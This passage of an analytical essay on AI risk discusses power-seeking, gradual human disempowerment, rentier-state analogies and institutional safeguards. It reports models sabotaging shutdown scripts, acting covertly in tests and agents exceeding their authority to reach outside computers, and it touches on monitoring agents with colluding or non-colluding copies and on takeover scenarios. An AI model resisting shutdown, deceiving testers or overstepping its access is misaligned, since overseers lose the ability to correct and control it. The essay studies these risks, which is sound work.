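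Tests of whether models resist being switched off had more mixed results. Palisade Research, a non-profit, found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Two researchers at Google DeepMind then showed that the resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutting down mattered more than finishing the task. That suggests the resistance came from unclear priorities more than from a drive to survive. But when Palisade clarified its own instructions, o3 and xAI's Grok 4 still sometimes interfered with the shutdown.

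There is also evidence that developers can reduce this kind of behaviour. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that o3 acted covertly in 13 per cent of tests before they trained it to reason about a written rule against doing so, and in 0.4 per cent afterwards. The trained model was also more likely to recognise that it was in a test, so it may have behaved better partly for that reason, as Carlsmith feared.

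In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their authority, in some cases reaching other organisations' computers. Carlsmith counts hacking and breaking out of a contained environment as power-seeking, so Hadshar's finding of no public examples is probably out of date. But an agent may break into a computer just to finish its task, and have no use for the computer afterwards. There is evidence that some agents will break rules and resist people when this helps them with a task, but it does not show that any of them has a stable, long-term aim of gaining control. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) goes too far in claiming that recent evidence suggests agents acquire goals of their own, such as survival.

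### The danger of an obedient AI

Even if every AI did as it was told, people might not be safe. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, argues that the main danger of artificial superintelligence is the power it confers, "whether that power is then wielded by humans or by out-of-control machines". He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking such a system for help making a deadly virus. In the 1990s Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that attracted scientists and engineers, tried to end the world and killed people with nerve gas. It lacked the competence to achieve its aim, which an obedient AI could supply.

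Developers can train an AI to refuse such requests, but the AI is then no longer simply obedient, and others may build versions that don't refuse. Nielsen expects armies, intelligence agencies and some open-source groups to want systems with fewer restrictions. Hinton adds that developers can't align AI with human values in general, because people's values conflict. He compares the attempt to drawing a line parallel to two lines that are at right angles.

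Nielsen also argues, more controversially, that research on controlling AI may increase the danger, because it makes AI a better product and so speeds up its development. For instance, training with human ratings made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, which helped start a race between companies. He would prefer people to work on institutions and defences outside those companies.

Nielsen is right that control over AI is not the same as safety from it. But a misaligned AI could take power from everyone, and better institutions alone wouldn't make it obey. He says control "might well be helpful and desirable", so his argument works better as a case for pursuing other measures alongside control. Defenders would also have obedient AI, though this may not help much against weapons that are far easier to use than to stop.

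Most people could also lose their power because machines obey, even if nothing is destroyed. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. Members of an elite Soviet unit would not storm the Russian parliament during the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, though perfectly obedient machines would have, and the coup collapsed within days.

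## Could humans lose power without anyone seizing it?

A coup needs someone who wants power, even if machines carry out the orders. But people could also lose power by handing AI one decision after another, each time for a good reason. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) describes an engineer whose team used to discuss hard problems for an hour or more. Now his colleagues ask why he doesn't just give the problem to Claude, which produces an impressive solution within minutes. He is happy with the solution but minds that the others no longer see him as an authority, even though nobody set out to take that authority from him.

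AI Impacts calls the general version of this "loss of control via inferiority". The full statement, in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, has five premises:

1. AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People will therefore give them most decisions where competence matters.
3. AI systems will often be able to make other decisions too, by manipulating situations.
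4. If AI systems make most decisions, humans will lose control of the future.
5. If humans don't control the future, it will be bad by human standards.

A shorter version of this argument, in AI Impacts' list of ten, leaves out manipulation. The argument is better without it, because people can delegate decisions to a system that has no goals or plans of its own. It then doesn't depend on agency, the premise Ngo was least confident in among his four.

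AI doesn't have to think better than people to get the work. AI Impacts notes that being cheaper or faster might be enough. Suppose an insurer pays a person $40 to assess a claim, and 2 per cent of assessments contain a mistake that costs $500. Each claim then costs $50 on average. If an AI does the assessment for $1 but makes such mistakes 6 per cent of the time, the average is $31. The insurer saves money by switching, even though the AI makes three times as many mistakes.

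People often hand over decisions in stages. In a 2026 pilot programme in Utah, an AI agent renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, and doctors must review its decisions for the first 1,250 patients, according to VKTR, a trade publication. If the doctors found no mistakes, the true error rate would probably be below 0.24 per cent, and it would be hard to justify paying them to check every renewal. People who keep checking may also do it badly. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* traces the main risks of military AI to automation bias, people's tendency to rely on it too much.

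The fourth premise is the weakest, because counting the decisions that AI makes is a poor way to measure its control. A self-driving car makes thousands of decisions on a journey while its passenger makes only one, but that one is where to go. Passengers lose control if the car also chooses the destination, if they can't tell where it is taking them, or if they can't get out.

People also disagree about whether a future outside human control would be bad. In Ngo's *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, the philosopher William MacAskill says it is fairly uncontroversial that history will eventually be mostly about what AI systems do, and that today's readers probably wouldn't want the result. Ngo replies that many people would dispute this, for instance because they think the result would be acceptable in the way our society might be to our great-great-grandparents. But people made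 the choices that led from their society to ours, and nothing guarantees that AI systems would stay as close to human values.

### How delegation could become irreversible

In Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), humans begin to lose control because some goals are easier to measure than others. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and see which work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because nobody can easily measure whether he chose well. Christiano expects AI to make people far better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure than goals that are hard to measure. Police forces could get better at reducing reported crime without preventing more of it, and investors could grow richer on paper while losing any real influence over what their companies do.

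For a while, people would notice these problems and choose better measures. Eventually society would become too complex for them to fix without AI, which would again pursue something easy to measure. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Many people would sense that something was wrong, but others could point to rising incomes, and people might never reach a point where they all agreed that humans had lost control.

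On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared AI systems to employees. He said that once people have delegated their work to 100 billion AI systems, they have no other way to get it done, and the systems could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change.

The second half of *What failure looks like* adds AI systems that seek influence. They make themselves useful until society could no longer recover if many of them failed together, and then stop cooperating, perhaps during a war or a cyberattack. Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it. One commenter worries that readers will imagine these outcomes without robot armies, and says that any effective army would be robotic by then. This half of the story therefore ends in a takeover, although delegation makes it possible, and only the first half describes people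 losing control without one.

Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, calls the end point the "obsolescence regime". She defined it in an interview for Rose's *Five ways AI might destroy the world* (Guardian, 2023) as a situation in which, for any task, you would rather ask an AI than a person. A company with only human decision-makers could not compete with companies that used AI, and a country with only human generals would lose wars. People would then be like children today, whose welfare depends mostly on whether adults look after their interests.

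The pressure this puts on companies depends on the size of AI's advantage. Suppose human-run and AI-run companies each begin with half of a market. If human-run companies grow by 5 per cent a year and AI-run ones by 15 per cent, the human-run companies have only 14 per cent of the market after 20 years. If the AI-run companies grow by 7 per cent, the human-run ones still have 41 per cent. A small advantage would leave plenty of time to change the rules. Falling behind is more dangerous in war, because a country that loses may not get another chance.

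Cotra said in 2023 that the world had not reached this regime. She wanted regulators to keep each new model only slightly larger than the last, so society would have time to adjust.

### Why institutions serve people

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed these ideas into a theory of whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without human work and thought. An employer who treats people too badly loses staff, and a government that ruins its taxpayers loses revenue. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it.

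People earn wages by working, and how they spend those wages influences what companies produce. If AI does more of the work, a larger share of income goes to the owners of AI and computing power. Companies then have more reason to build data centres and less reason to make things that ordinary people want. Consumers can still choose between products, but their spending has less influence on what the economy produces.

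States need people to pay taxes, run offices and fight, and this need has sometimes helped people win political rights. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918, after millions had served in the First World War. During the Vietnam War, Americans who wanted to lower the voting age argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. But people have also won rights without being needed as soldiers, as women in New Zealand did when they gained the vote in 1893. If AI generated the revenue, ran the offices and did the fighting, governments would lose one of their reasons to listen to citizens.

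Cultures need people to create ideas and pass them on, which limits how harmful a successful idea can be. The Shakers, an American religious movement that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful. AI could write stories, recommend them and discuss them with lonely people at any hour. It could also pass ideas to other AI systems, and ideas that spread that way could thrive even if they harmed the people who adopted them.

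Changes in one system could speed up changes in the others. AI companies could spend their profits on lobbying for looser rules and then replace more workers. Those workers would have less money to give to political campaigns or newspapers. People who had grown fond of AI companions might be more willing to let AI run public services, which would make the state less dependent on human officials. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could end up unable to control resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to get what they need to live.

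Humans could lose power without anyone building a rogue AI. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects people to give AI ever more power voluntarily, even if every system serves its user faithfully. Grace's summary of the case for AI risk describes a different gradual route, in which superhuman AI collects power and resources itself because its intelligence makes them easier to get.

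| System | What it needs people for | What AI would have to do adequately |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work, management, spending | Most office jobs and routine management, then physical work |
| State | Taxes, administration, force | Earn taxable profits, process claims and permits, guard, patrol and fight |
| Culture | Creating ideas and passing them on | Write, compose, recommend and hold conversations |

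These are mostly ordinary tasks, and AI would only need to do them acceptably and cheaply. A clerk loses the job to an AI that is good enough at filing and costs almost nothing. The argument therefore requires less capable AI than the headline "Better at everything" suggests. That headline ran on a Guardian article by David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, which the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* summarises. The argument also doesn't require the "powerful AI" that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes in *The Adolescence of Technology* as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.

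Outperforming people across a wide range of tasks is also a demanding condition. AI already does many of the cultural tasks, but it is still worse than people at most physical work, including policing a street. But a government would not have to replace every soldier. If holding a capital city takes 100,000 troops now and AI reduces that to 5,000, the government has to keep only those 5,000 loyal.

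### A state that lives off AI companies

Imagine a country where wages total 1,000 units a year and AI companies make profits of 100. The government taxes both at 30 per cent. Later, AI takes over much of the work, so wages fall to 200 and AI profits rise to 2,000. The government is considering a law that would move electricity from data centres to ordinary businesses, raising wages by 10 per cent and cutting AI profits by 2 per cent.

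| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from wages | 300 | 60 |
| Tax from AI companies | 30 | 600 |
| Share of revenue from AI companies | 9% | 91% |
| Effect of the law on revenue | +29.4 | −6 |

In the second case, the same law drains the treasury instead of filling it. The government still has plenty of money. By taxing AI profits at about 42 per cent, it could pay for the same public services as before and replace all the take-home pay people had lost. But it no longer needs people to prosper in order to pay its bills. Today, individual income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of American federal revenue.

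*Intelligence Curse*, named after a similar worry about countries rich in natural resources, predicts that capital and control over AI will come to matter far more than people. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick quotes an unnamed AI chief executive who says democracy's balance of power is "premised on the average person having leverage through creating economic value".

Oil-rich states give some idea of what happens when that leverage is weak. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that their governments could keep taxes low, buy support and pay for large security forces. Kuwait gets about 90 per cent of its revenue from oil and has no personal income tax. Its emir suspended parliament in 2024. When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011,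 the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in spending on wages, housing and other benefits.

Such comparisons can mistake the effect of a country's earlier history for the effect of oil. The Gulf states, for example, were already monarchies when they found it. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, some from 1800, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil had hindered democracy mainly since the 1970s, when governments took over the industry from foreign companies and began to collect much more of the oil revenue.

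Some resource-rich countries are clear exceptions. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has saved much of the income in a public fund. It is an imperfect test, because the government still taxes its citizens heavily and has never depended on oil as Kuwait does. Botswana has relied heavily on diamonds but has held competitive elections since independence in 1966, and in 2024 voters removed the party that had governed throughout. In Venezuela, however, Hugo Chávez and his successor used oil money to strengthen their hold on power after decades of competitive elections.

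The evidence suggests that oil revenue helps autocrats stay in office more reliably than it destroys established democracies. Most leading AI companies are based in countries with old institutions, so Norway may be a better guide than Kuwait to what would happen there. But AI differs from oil in two ways that make the risk greater. AI companies can threaten to move abroad, which the owner of an oil field can't do with the field. AI could also replace soldiers, whereas even the richest oil monarch still needs people who will obey.

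The Gulf states also show that being needed doesn't by itself give people power. Foreigners make up almost nine-tenths of Qatar's population and do most of the work, but they have no vote and can lose their right to stay. Qatari citizens live well, though few of them do work that others couldn't do, and they have little say over who governs. A population living on AI revenue might end up in a similar position, comfortable as long as its rulers chose to be generous.

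### Why people might keep control

AI Impacts objects that people already own software that far outperforms them at its job and makes countless "decisions" without disempowering them. Automated trading shows how this can work. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes as programs traded with each other too quickly for people to follow. A safety rule at the Chicago futures exchange stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. People had kept control by deciding in advance when the machines should stop. They could write that rule because they knew what a crash looked like, but it is harder to write one for a slow decline in human influence.

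People can also lose the skills they would need to take a task back from AI. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to help find growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22 per cent of examinations, down from 28 per cent before the clinics introduced AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so AI may not explain the whole drop.

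Users might protect themselves by choosing among competing systems, or by having one AI check another. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up how did it happen*, a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor points out that a user can set several copies of a model, each with a different prompt, to watch an agent, because copies don't currently collude. If the copies shared an agenda of their own, adding more monitors wouldn't help.

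Users might still choose badly, like the eight-year-old in Cotra's example who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers some evidence about what users reward. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which risked distorting beliefs about reality, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. But users tended to rate potentially distorting conversations more favourably than others. Competition for users could therefore make the problem worse, at least where people judge a system by how it makes them feel. The study measured risk in single conversations, so it can't show whether society as a whole is losing influence.

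Ownership and votes could protect people who no longer do useful work, although owners can lose control to managers they don't understand. Governments already spend huge sums on pensioners, partly because pensioners vote in large numbers. If AI replaced nearly everyone's work, most voters would want generous public payments, and a party that ignored this shared interest would lose.

That protection lasts only while governments have to respect elections. Soldiers can refuse orders, as some did in Moscow in 1991, and Fisher points out in *Liberty by Design* that employees can also expose an institution's abuses to the public. A fully automated institution has no one to do either. Replacing soldiers with AI therefore looks more dangerous than replacing taxpayers, since a state could probably draw most of its revenue from AI and stay democratic if people still made up its police and army.

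AI that was loyal to ordinary people could also warn them that they were losing influence, explain complicated laws, and bargain for them with companies that had their own AI. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because competition would still push everyone towards giving up control. For example, two countries might both prefer to keep human generals, but each would fear that the other would switch to AI first. If they could not reach an agreement, a loyal AI adviser might tell each government to switch.

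The same advisers could help the two governments negotiate an agreement and check that both were keeping it. Mowshowitz thinks humans would be unlikely to survive gradual disempowerment for long, but with loyal AI this would require people to see the danger coming, have expert help, and still fail to cooperate year after year. That is possible but far from certain. Countries have sometimes cooperated, as when they agreed in 1987 to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The outlook is worse if the most capable AI is loyal only to the companies and governments that own it.

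Another objection is that the process might interrupt itself. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, along with the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI progress continues without a break while people gradually lose power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path where AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford to live. Long before that, falling incomes would probably hurt the companies that sell to those people, and angry voters would demand restrictions. A recession could also cut off investment in new chips.

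An interruption would not necessarily save people, though. Kasirzadeh worries that many smaller disruptions could weaken society until one shock brings on a catastrophe, and a recession might be that shock. Christiano expects popular movements for reform too, but he thinks they would struggle to find the right target. What people could do would depend partly on how much time they had. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work, and they expect people to spend more of their working time supervising AI. Decades would give voters several elections in which to respond, provided supervisors still understood the work well enough to notice when something was wrong.
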